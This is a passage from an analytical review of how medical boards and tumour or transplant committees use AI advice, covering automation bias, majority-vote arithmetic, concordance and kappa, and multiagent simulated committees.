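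Leivaditis and colleagues prefer what they call calibrated reliance, in which a model's influence grows with the evidence for it. To apply this, a board could start from the model's probability if the model has performed well in patients similar to the one under review, and depart from it only for a specific reason that the members write down. If nobody has tested the model on such patients, the board could start from its own estimate and adjust it only slightly for the model's output.

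A surgeon who has examined the patient and found him fitter than his records suggest may have reason to depart from the model's estimate, but she should first check what the model already takes into account. Poor mobility is one of the 18 factors in EuroSCORE II, so if the records describe his mobility correctly, her observation that he walks well adds little. If the records wrongly list his mobility as poor, she should correct the entry and run the model again.

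## Do boards resist wrong algorithmic advice better than single clinicians?

Rules for weighing an algorithm's output protect patients only if somebody at the meeting notices an error and mentions it. A board has more people who might notice, but they all look at the same output, and each may assume that a colleague has checked it.

The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers have measured it many times in individual clinicians, but there is much less evidence on teams. A PubMed search for 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gave a clinical team wrong AI advice, and Leivaditis and colleagues, who covered the literature up to August 2026, list studies of heart teams working with AI as a priority for future research. Any answer must therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly on how boards talk and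 how single clinicians and aircraft crews react to bad advice.

### How boards reason without AI

In *A multicentre cross-sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*, Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2020) analysed 30 filmed weekly meetings of three British teams, which treated breast, bowel and gynaecological cancers. The teams had 44 members and discussed 822 cases. Trained observers scored each discussion on how fully the team presented the patient's history, scans, pathology, other illnesses, circumstances and wishes, and on how well each profession contributed.

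Discussions scored higher when members asked more questions and gave more answers, when more people attended, and when the case was clinically complex. They scored lower when time was short, when there were administrative problems, and when members reacted negatively to each other. Scores also fell in the second half of meetings, although those cases were simpler.

Some of this is built into the scoring, since a larger team has more people who can contribute. The scores also measure how thorough a discussion was, so a team could score well and still choose the wrong treatment. The result about negative reactions is hard to apply to AI because the observers grouped disagreement, which a board needs when an output is wrong, with hostility, tension and whispering. The result about questions is more useful, because asking where a number came from is the simplest way to expose a bad one.

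*Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* looked more closely at 24 of the same 822 discussions. British guidelines expect all five clinical professions required at these meetings to contribute to every case. All five spoke in only two of the 24 cases, four spoke in nine, and two or three spoke in the other 13. Surgeons took part in every stage, from presenting the patient to stating the decision, in 83% of cases, compared with 8% for oncologists. Radiologists and pathologists joined only the discussion in between. In two cases, nobody stated the final decision to the whole team.

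The sample is small, and the researchers picked recordings with clear sound, which may have favoured discussions with fewer voices. They also left out cases that came to the board with a specific question for the radiologist, pathologist or oncologist, so these specialists probably speak more often than they did in this sample. Silence can also be harmless if a member has nothing to add. Still, the radiologist would be most likely to know if an AI system misread a scan, and the radiologist had no part in stating the decision at these meetings.

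For *Decision making in liver transplant selection committees* (2011), researchers observed 63 meetings at four American centres and interviewed 50 committee members. The committees mostly worked through possible reasons to exclude a patient, such as being too well, too sick or too old, having another serious illness, misusing alcohol or drugs, or having too little support. Members were often distressed at deciding who lived or died. Unwritten policies regularly got in the way of good group decisions, as did members' uncertainty about whether their role was to argue for the patient or to look after a scarce supply of organs.

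A committee that is looking for reasons to exclude people might accept a wrongly high risk score more readily than a wrongly low one. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check. The committees' psychosocial objections also correlated strongly with patients' socioeconomic status. A model trained on their past decisions could repeat this pattern without any member finding it odd.

### Do boards improve care?

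Boards often change a patient's initial treatment plan. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* cites a Brazilian hospital where the board changed the treatment in 25.7% of 413 cases, and a thoracic board that changed 40% of plans for lung cancer and 26% for oesophageal cancer. These boards evidently did more than approve what the referring doctor proposed, which gives a little hope that they would also question an algorithm. But the figures don't show whether the new plans were better.

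The same review cites a Scottish study of 13,722 women with breast cancer, in which the introduction of multidisciplinary care was associated with an 18% lower rate of death from the disease. It also cites a pooled analysis of 20 lung cancer studies, in which patients whose cases went to a multidisciplinary meeting had a 37% lower death rate than other patients.

Confounding is a problem because the patients who reached a board may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. Patients who are too ill for any treatment, or who die within weeks of diagnosis, may never be discussed. Those who are discussed would then live longer on average even if the meeting achieved nothing. In the lung cancer analysis, patients discussed at a meeting had three times the odds of having their cancer confirmed by a tissue sample. The meetings may have prompted these biopsies, or the patients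 may have been fitter to begin with.

Comparing patients from before and after a board's introduction avoids some of this, but other parts of their care may change over the same period. At one centre, median survival for inoperable lung cancer rose from 3.2 to 6.6 months after a team began to meet, and the share of patients who had chemotherapy rose from 7% to 23%. The team may well have caused both changes, but drugs and scans could also have improved in those years. In a study from the São Paulo cancer institute, patients with advanced cancer of the larynx survived far more often after surgery than after chemotherapy with radiotherapy before the institute formally introduced its board. Afterwards, the two treatments had similar results. The surgeons who wrote the review take this as evidence that joint decisions improve outcomes. But doctors may have begun to send different patients to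 each treatment, and a smaller gap between treatments doesn't by itself show that more patients survived.

The Scottish study is the most convincing of these because it was large and had a comparison group, though hospitals that reorganise their care usually change several things at once. The São Paulo surgeons consider the value of boards established, whereas Soukup and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the evidence for boards' effectiveness "remains unclear". Boards probably help some patients, but nobody can say confidently how much. They could do this by suggesting a treatment that the referring doctor had not considered, and still be poor at spotting a false risk estimate.

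### What wrong advice does to one clinician

The most informative experiment on individual clinicians is by Wang and colleagues (2023), as described by Leivaditis and colleagues. Forty clinicians examined 200 knee cases for a torn ligament, once with AI help and once without. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors.

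The 45.5% sounds worse than it is. The clinicians made 8,000 readings with the AI and got 290 wrong. In 132 of those, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong answer. In another 833 readings, the AI put a clinician right. The clinicians were clearly better off with the software, although it also led them into errors that they would not have made alone. When the AI contradicted a clinician who had been right without it, the clinician gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time. (There were two weeks between the two rounds, so a few people would have changed their minds anyway.)

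The clinicians were misled most when the system reported low confidence, even though the researchers had shown them examples of wrong outputs before the test and told them to be careful in such cases. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. Asking board members therefore won't reveal how much they defer to the AI.

Over the 200 cases, the AI misled sports medicine experts an average of 1.6 times each, trainees 3.1 times, and orthopaedic doctors from outside the field 4.5 times. For any single AI output, most board members are also outside the relevant field. A radiologist can judge an AI's reading of a scan much better than the surgeon or the nurse can, so giving all three opinions equal weight would be a mistake.

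Another experiment found much greater deference to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of those 40 mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

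| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists were reading images in their own field, so expertise alone can't explain why Wang's clinicians resisted wrong advice better. The difference may be that Wang's clinicians had seen the system fail before they started, while the mammogram readers had just watched it get ten cases in a row right. Hospitals usually introduce a model by telling staff how accurate it is, which is closer to the mammogram experiment.

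Most other studies report smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates for its wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students).

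People can also follow advice that they say they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The same article cites an experiment with 223 dermatologists who relied on AI very little. Explaining a model's answer doesn't reliably help either. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised survey of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. A systematically biased model made their diagnoses less accurate, and commonly used explanations based on highlighted images did not prevent this.

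Clinicians can avoid automation bias by ignoring the AI, but that also harms patients. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. In 499 assessments in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right 31.7% of the time.

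Because the AI was usually right, the more revealing cases are those where the clinician was right and the AI was wrong. There were at most 46 of these, and the clinicians abandoned the correct diagnosis in 13, or at least 28%. This is close to the rate in Wang's experiment.

All these tests have a clear right answer, which decisions about major surgery often lack. Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, used problems closer to those a heart team faces. They wrote 15 difficult scenarios and had five language models answer them. Five senior surgeons then judged each answer yes or no on ten questions, such as whether it was safe for the patient. The surgeons could change their verdicts after seeing reference answers prepared by other surgeons. They changed 7.57% of all verdicts from yes to no and 2.59% from no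 to yes. The gap was wider on the five most heavily weighted questions, which included safety (10.16% against 3.68%).

Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons tend to accept plausible but wrong reasoning. That may be true, but a surgeon who abandons her verdict after reading the reference answer may just be deferring to it. Even after seeing the reference answers, the surgeons agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so it isn't clear who was wrong at the start. The models included GPT-4 and o1, which newer models have long surpassed. Better models should make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

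### Are two pilots better than one?

Aviation psychologists studied automation bias long before it became a concern in hospitals, and they tested whether a second person helps. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the machine. A board makes an error of omission if it misses a heart attack that an AI summary left out, and an error of commission if it turns down a fit patient because of a false risk score.

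*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right 94% of the time, and the students knew that it could fail and that their gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. It also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so the pattern was much the same as in the knee experiment.

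In a later experiment, reported in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as solo performers to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Experiments with both professional pilots and students found that the bias persisted in crews, even with better displays and training in checking the automation.

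This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a second person checking is enough, but a board has some advantages over a crew that might help. Its members know different things about a patient, as a surgeon and a pathologist do, whereas two pilots have much the same training and look at the same instruments. A board can also postpone a decision and send someone to check the file, while a crew has to react during the flight. However, a crew can see plainly from its gauges when the automation is wrong, and a board often has nothing so reliable to compare an output with.

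Evidence is mixed on whether accountability makes people check automated advice more carefully. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Some other experiments have found that accountability improves performance. For a board, the safest reading is that requiring a signature will do little to make members check the output if they don't already feel responsible for it.

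Mosier and colleagues also noticed that the pilots, when describing how they had made their decisions, tended to "remember" seeing information that had never been there. A board that writes down its reasons a day after the meeting could similarly record checks that nobody made, which is a good argument for writing down the reasons while the members are still in the room.

### What a majority vote does to an error

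The usual argument for boards is that several people are less likely to be wrong than one. Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient would survive an operation. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All five are right in about 33% of cases, exactly four in 41% and exactly three in 20%. The majority is therefore right in 94.2% of cases, compared with 80% for a single member.

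The board members now have an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each member adopts its answer with probability 0.6 and otherwise judges the case as before, with a 0.8 chance of being right. When the AI is right, each member is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92%, and the majority is right 99.5% of the time. When the AI is wrong, a member is right only if she ignores it and judges correctly, which has probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and the majority is right only 19% of the time.

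Over 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900 and wrong in 100. The board gets about 896 of the 900 right and 19 of the 100, for a total of 915, compared with 942 if it had no AI. A single clinician who defers at the same rate gets 860 right overall, including 32 of the 100 where the AI is wrong. So the board is more accurate overall than the single clinician but catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

When a board decides by majority vote, adding members makes it more likely to be right if each member has a better than even chance of being right, and less likely if the chance is worse than even. With these numbers, adding members hurts when members adopt the AI's answer more than 37.5% of the time.

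| How often each member adopts the AI's answer | Single clinician right when the AI is wrong | Board right when the AI is wrong | Board right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 94% | 94.2% |
| 20% | 64% | 75% | 94.6% |
| 40% | 48% | 46% | 93.3% |
| 60% | 32% | 19% | 91.5% |
| 80% | 16% | 3% | 90.3% |

The experiments fall on both sides of this threshold. Clinicians in Wang's study gave up a right answer about 24% of the time, and at least 28% of the time for the ear diagnoses. At those rates, a vote among five people would catch more of the AI's errors than one person would. In the mammogram experiment, the fall in accuracy corresponds to deference of roughly 45% among very experienced readers and 75% among inexperienced ones, rates at which a vote would do worse than a single reader. A board's value as a safeguard may therefore depend less on its size than on how its members first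 got to know the software. Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output might also keep deference below the threshold.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that members are equally skilled, err independently, and are equally likely to defer in every case. None of these assumptions holds for a real board, and the last matters most. Suppose instead that 60 of the AI's 100 errors are so convincing that every member accepts them, and the other 40 are so obvious that no member does. A single clinician still gets 32 of the 100 right, but the board now gets 38, because its members vote independently on the 40 obvious errors. The board now does slightly better than a single clinician instead of worse, although the average rate of deference is the same. The 19% therefore illustrates what voting can do and is not a forecast.

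Hierarchy makes a board perform more like a single clinician. If the other four members always follow the senior surgeon, the board appears to agree but is right only as often as she is. In this example, that is 32% of the time when the AI is wrong.

Board members also discuss cases, which voting models leave out. Suppose that any member who spots an AI error can always convince the rest. The board then fails only if all five members miss the error. The chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%, so the board would catch 85% of the AI's errors. This is very optimistic, because the member must speak up and the others must recognise that she is right. But individual members are equally good at spotting errors in both cases, so the gap between 19% and 85% comes entirely from the discussion.

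The number of members who speak also matters. If only two of the five give a view, the chance that at least one of those two has spotted the error is 54%, and with three it is 69%. In more than half of the British discussions that researchers transcribed, only two or three professions spoke, so a five-member board may in practice provide only two independent checks.

Soukup and colleagues cite earlier research in which group interaction reduced overconfidence by 24% compared with deciding alone, and also reduced errors. But discussion can also spread mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers significantly less accurate whichever label it had. If the first person to speak at a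 meeting has already adopted the AI's error, the others may follow it because they hear it as a colleague's opinion, even those who would have been suspicious of the software.

An experiment could settle much of this without risk to patients. Researchers could give specialists past cases with AI outputs, a few of them deliberately wrong, and have some specialists judge the cases alone and others as a board. The errors would have to be about as rare as they are in practice, because people who see a wrong answer in every third case will soon stop trusting the system. At an error rate of 10%, a board would need to discuss 200 cases to see 20 wrong outputs, which would take about five meetings of 40 cases each. The researchers should also ask each member privately what she noticed. If some members noticed an error that the board missed, the hospital needs to change how it runs the meeting, but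 a better discussion would not have helped with an error that nobody noticed.

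## What does agreement between AI and medical boards show?

Most researchers who compare AI systems with boards do not show the board the AI's output. They give a model the file that a board saw, ask it for a treatment plan, and measure how often the two recommend the same thing, which is called concordance. Concordance is easy to measure, and measuring it puts no patient at risk. It is often above 80%, and people easily mistake it for a score of how well the AI performed.

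### How a concordance study works

*Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 patients whose cases came before a tumour board in Van, Turkey, for the first time. A doctor who had not attended the meetings and did not know the board's decisions wrote up each patient's symptoms, other illnesses, scans, pathology and laboratory results. The researchers gave this document to ChatGPT-4o, asked for a treatment plan and allowed no follow-up questions. They then sorted the model's plans and the board's decisions into nine broad categories, such as surgery, radiotherapy, more tests, or neoadjuvant treatment (treatment to shrink the tumour before an operation).

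ChatGPT's recommendation fell in the same category as the board's for 84 of the 100 patients. ChatGPT recommended more tests in all 11 cases where the board did. Ten of the 16 disagreements were about whether to operate immediately or give other treatment first. In one of these, ChatGPT recommended surgery for a man with pancreatic cancer whom the board considered inoperable because the tumour had grown into his blood vessels. In another, the board chose surgery for advanced stomach cancer because the tumour was causing an obstruction, while ChatGPT recommended other treatment first.

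The board never saw the model's answers, so the answers can't have influenced its decisions. For the same reason, the study can't show what the board would have done with them.

The model had an easier task than the board in one respect. A doctor had already decided which facts belonged in the document, and the researchers left out patients whose information was incomplete. Boards spend part of their time working out what is missing from a file.

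### Correcting for chance

A board and an AI that both recommend the same treatment for most patients will often agree by chance. Suppose each recommends surgery in 80% of cases, but the AI picks its cases at random. Both will recommend surgery in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and something else in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree in 68% of cases even though the AI uses no information about the patients.

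Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the board and the AI agree in 84% of cases, and chance would predict agreement in 68%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

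The decisions in Van were more varied, so chance alone would have produced agreement in only about 32% of cases, and the same 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.76. Dogan and colleagues calculate this kappa correctly but report it as a "concordance rate of 76.4%". They then discuss the "remaining 23.6%" of cases as disagreements, although only 16 patients had different recommendations.

*Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's decisions with the recommendations in the minutes of a tumour board in Athens for 599 patients with cancer of the cervix, womb, ovary or vulva. The table gives the results for three kinds of decision, and its chance column can be calculated from the other two columns.

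| Decision | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 89.5% | about 71% | 0.64 |
| Chemotherapy | 91.8% | about 70% | 0.73 |
| Targeted or hormonal therapy | 93.2% | about 84% | 0.56 |

Targeted or hormonal therapy has the highest observed agreement and the lowest kappa. This is probably because few patients needed these drugs, so a model that rarely recommended them would usually match the board.

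GPT-5 and the board agreed less often about the stage of the cancer (77.1%) than about treatment. They also had 2.79 times the odds of disagreeing about treatment when the cancer had come back. Earlier treatment limits what doctors can do for these patients, so they are among those who most need a board. (The researchers date their use of GPT-5 to March 2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August, so either the date or the model's name is wrong.)

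Ignoring chance can make a nearly useless result look good. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, built a system for breast cancer meetings that runs on one small computer in the hospital, so patients' data stay there. The system transcribes the discussion instead of reading a prepared file, then extracts a description of each case and looks up the relevant British guidelines. It marks each of 66 possible interventions as "yes", "no" or "not enough information".

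In a small test, members of a breast cancer team in Hull recorded new discussions of six old cases, and the researchers withheld the treatment part of each discussion from the system. With "not enough information" counted as "no", the system answered 83.6% of the 396 items correctly, compared with 80.8% for ChatGPT-5.2. But kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.21 for the system and 0.03 for ChatGPT-5.2.

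The published figures imply that the correct answer was "yes" for 44 of the 396 items. The hospital's system found 14 of these and ChatGPT found 6. A program that always answered "no", and so never recommended any treatment, would have scored 88.9%, higher than both.

Kappa's own weakness is that its usual form treats all disagreements as equally serious. Recommending an unnecessary scan lowers kappa as much as recommending the removal of a healthy organ.

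### How much of the plan has to match?

Concordance also depends on how much detail the researchers compare. In Van, they counted two recommendations for surgery as a match regardless of the type of operation. In Athens, the reviewers ignored differences in chemotherapy drugs and the number of cycles. Focusing on major differences is reasonable, but it means a model could match the board on chemotherapy and still recommend the wrong drugs.

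Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, looked at plans in more detail. They tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 72 patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. They used the decisions of each patient's oncologist, sometimes made with a board's advice, as the reference. A language model was given those decisions and could search the medical literature. It wrote about 16 scoring criteria per patient, which added points for good recommendations and subtracted points for bad ones.

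The best score, 0.594 out of 1, came from Claude Opus 4.8 in a setup that let it create helper agents and have another agent check the facts. An agent here is a language model with a particular job and, usually, tools such as a search engine. Giving models more tools and helpers improved some scores and lowered others.

An oncologist then checked every claim in ten plans that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written using the same arrangement, and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong recommendations and 12 missing ones. Another 17 recommendations were correct but had incorrect justifications. A concordance study would count those 17 as successes, although a board that relied on them would give its patients false explanations. The checking took about 95 minutes per patient, which no board could spare.

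The review covered only ten plans and relied on one oncologist, and nobody has compared the automatically written criteria with ones written by doctors. Still, the oncologist found problems that counting matches would have missed.

For *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), Li, Ge and colleagues collected 611 cases from 219 recorded tumour board meetings on YouTube. They gave 14 models the case summaries and slides from 184 test cases and had each model write a full discussion between specialists, ending with a conclusion. Another language model scored each conclusion from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the real board's decisions about drugs, surgery, next steps and clinical trials. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 2.78, in a group that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

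All of these models scored low, even though they are much newer than the GPT-4o model that matched 84 of the 100 decisions in Van. Their task was much harder, because they had to match a whole plan rather than one of nine categories, and more than a third of the recorded discussions were about cancer that had spread. The scores may also be inaccurate, because Li and colleagues have not yet checked their scoring model against clinicians' judgments.

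In one recorded case, somebody proposed a second course of radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been. The radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a high dose, and the board eventually decided to monitor him instead. A model has to take the earlier dose into account itself, because no colleague with separate knowledge of the patient is there to mention it.

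### When the board is the answer key

A more basic problem is that the board may be wrong, which even a perfect way of comparing plans wouldn't fix. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment and the board chooses it for 90 of them. An AI that is always right will agree with the board on only those 90 patients and score 90%, while an AI that copies the board, including its mistakes, will score 100%. Kappa doesn't solve this, because it also measures agreement with the board.

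The 16 disagreements in Van could all have been ChatGPT's errors, or all the board's, or a mixture. Some of the 84 agreements could have been shared errors. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which decisions would turn out better for the patients.

In an early study of IBM's Watson for Oncology, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared the treatments Watson recommended for breast cancer in 2016 with the decisions a tumour board had made between 2014 and 2016. The two agreed in 73% of cases. The board then did a blinded review of the cases on which they had differed and changed some of its decisions, which raised agreement to 93%.

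Treatment had probably changed since some of the original decisions. But the board reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so the rate of agreement could not have fallen. If it had also reviewed a sample of the cases where it had agreed, it might have changed some of those decisions too.

A patient may have more than one good treatment option. When the models in the Hull study wrote their recommendations as ordinary text, they often suggested interventions that weren't in the board's plan. Experts judged between 47% and 78% of these additions appropriate, depending on the model and its instructions. A simple comparison with the board's plan would have counted all of these additions as errors.

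Having a second board judge the same cases would make concordance easier to interpret. If two good boards agree on 85% of patients, an AI that agrees with one of them on 84% is doing roughly as well as another board. If the two boards agree on 98%, the same AI looks much worse. None of these recent studies included a second board.

Other study designs could show whether the AI was right where it differed from the board. Specialists from another hospital could receive both plans in the same format, without being told which came from the AI, and say which they preferred and whether either was unsafe. They should also review some cases where the AI and the board agreed, for the reason the Watson study illustrates. Their verdict would still be an opinion, however, and they may make the same mistakes as the board if they have the same habits.

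Patients' outcomes are a less subjective measure than agreement, but each patient receives only one plan, the AI's or the board's. Comparing patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's advice with those whose treatment didn't can mislead, because boards often depart from standard treatment for frail patients. If the AI always recommends standard treatment, the patients who received it will tend to live longer even if the AI's advice is no better than the board's.

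A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could let some boards see the AI output and not others, and compare how their patients fared. It would also capture the effects of automation bias, which concordance studies can't.

But the trial might have to be very large. Suppose the AI output changes the treatment of 10% of patients and raises their two-year survival from 70% to 80%. Survival across all patients then rises by only one percentage point. Researchers would need about 33,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

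Researchers could instead randomise only the patients about whom the board and the AI disagree, giving half of them the board's plan and half the AI's. They would need about 290 patients in each group, so they would have to screen about 5,800 patients to find 580 disagreements. The trial would be ethical only if the board considered both plans acceptable and the patient consented, so it would exclude the plans that worried the board most. It would also measure which plan was better, not how boards respond to AI output. For moderate disagreements, though, it seems the most practical way to find out which plan is better.

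### AI systems that simulate a whole committee

In *A multiagent large language model-based system to simulate the liver transplant selection committee* (2026), Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues built an AI version of the committee itself, with four agents in the roles of liver specialist, surgeon, cardiologist and social worker. According to Kolbinger and Kather's *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (2026), the agents read standardised case descriptions, which an AI had summarised from an American transplant registry, and together recommended or declined a transplant.

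Across 8,412 cases, the simulated committee was 98.2% accurate at identifying conditions that absolutely rule out a transplant. It was 94.9% accurate at predicting a survival benefit at six months and 92.0% accurate at one year.

The last two figures don't measure agreement with a committee. According to *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, an article from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where the researchers developed the system, the AI made an error if it accepted a patient who then died within the period, or if it declined a patient whom a real committee had accepted. This improves on an ordinary concordance study in one way, because the AI can get credit for disagreeing with a real committee if the patient died soon after the transplant.

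However, the term "survival benefit" overstates what the researchers tested. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* explains that the real patients in the study had all received a liver. Their records show how long they lived with the new liver but not how long they would have lived without it. Some might have survived for a year without a transplant, and they would still count as having benefited.

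The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline. Roughly nine in ten American liver recipients survive the first year, so a system that accepted every recipient would be correct about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 92.0% is much less impressive against that baseline than against the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

The 98.2% figure comes from simulated patients with conditions that automatically rule out a transplant. A good checklist might do nearly as well on these cases. Real committees spend much of their effort on less clear cases, such as a patient who has recently stopped drinking and has little support at home. If the committee turns that patient down, there is no record of how he would have done with a new liver. The study therefore can't show whether the AI would have saved people whom human committees wrongly rejected.

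Kim, Murray and colleagues (2025), who tested language models on kidney allocation, make the related argument that accuracy measures don't account for the lack of a clear right answer about who should get an organ. Even if people knew how long each candidate would live with a transplant, they could still disagree about whether to favour the sickest candidate or the one who would gain the most years.

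### Differences between groups of patients

Hasjim and colleagues also checked whether the simulated committee treated groups of patients differently. They judged its decisions fair overall, but it recommended transplants somewhat less often for women, for Hispanic and multiracial patients, and for people whose liver failure came from bile duct disease. It also recommended them less often for people with only a grade-school education and, unexpectedly, for people from well-off areas.

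*Position*, a machine-learning conference paper about AI committees in transplant medicine, is more critical. It reports that a simulated liver-transplant committee systematically disadvantaged patients by sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and attributes this to the AI agents' reliance on facts such as insurance type and education.

One group may have died more often after transplants, so a lower rate of recommendations does not by itself prove unfairness. Researchers also need to know how often the AI declined patients in each group who went on to survive. A difference between groups in this rate can have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a third of the patients are women, and the system wrongly declines 5% of the men and 8% of the women who would survive. Its overall accuracy will be only about one percentage point lower than if it wrongly declined 5% of both.

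Human committees are not a neutral standard either. Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues studied real liver transplant decisions in *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* and found that each of several social factors was associated with a 5 to 14 percentage point lower chance of getting onto the waiting list. An AI that matched those decisions perfectly would score 100% on concordance and reproduce the same disadvantages. Judging an AI by patients' survival avoids some of this, but only patients accepted by a committee have post-transplant survival records.

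No real committee used Hasjim and colleagues' system in the study. UHN reports that the team is now evaluating it at centres in several countries. Kolbinger and Kather describe such systems as "already close to clinical-grade maturity". That seems premature, since they also note that nobody has yet evaluated one prospectively.

Almeida and colleagues describe EvoMDT, a similar system for cancer in which five agents draw up a treatment plan and the system revises its own instructions after each task. On the records of 405 patients, its answers were comparable in quality to those of physicians. But experts again wrote the reference plans, so the result has the same limits as other concordance studies.

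### Can a simulated panel be accountable?

A simulated panel can meet part of what accountability requires by giving reasons for its recommendation and answering any number of questions about them. But accountability also requires that someone can impose consequences, and no consequence would matter to the panel's AI agents. Patients can sue the members of a human board, and regulators can investigate them. If a simulated panel harms a patient, the patient has to pursue the people who built it, bought it or followed its advice instead.

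The reasons an AI gives may also be unreliable. Kolbinger and Kather hope that written reasoning, linked to the patient's records and to guidelines, will help human committees check a recommendation and take responsibility for it. This could work if the links are accurate and someone has time to follow them. The oncologist who checked Gemini's plans needed about 95 minutes for each, and found that many correct recommendations had incorrect justifications.

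A simulated panel may provide fewer independent checks than it appears to. On a human board, the surgeon may have examined the patient and the radiologist has looked at the scans. Hasjim and colleagues' four agents all worked from the same AI-written summaries, so none could have noticed an omission. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among four specialists. A human committee might still be more inclined to defer if it saw four agents labelled as specialists agree, though nobody seems to have tested this.

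One advantage of simulation is that a hospital can run the same case again with a single fact changed. If the simulated panel accepts a woman for a transplant but declines her when only her education or insurance is different, the hospital has found a problem that it could not demonstrate as clearly with a human committee. It could then remove that fact from the case description or stop using the system. This would help the human committee justify its decisions, but the committee would still be accountable for them. Divya Sharma, a senior researcher on the liver study, told York University that final responsibility "must always remain with transplant teams".

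Developers can give an agent any role, including patient advocate. On a simulated tumour board, such an agent might usefully raise the question of whether a gentler treatment would be enough. But it would have only the information in the file, so adding it would not help represent a patient who cares for someone and dreads months of sickness, unless somebody had recorded what he wanted. A human patient representative may not know his wishes either, but she can insist that the board find out before it decides, and refuse to support its recommendation if it doesn't.

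## What do ethicists and patient representatives add?

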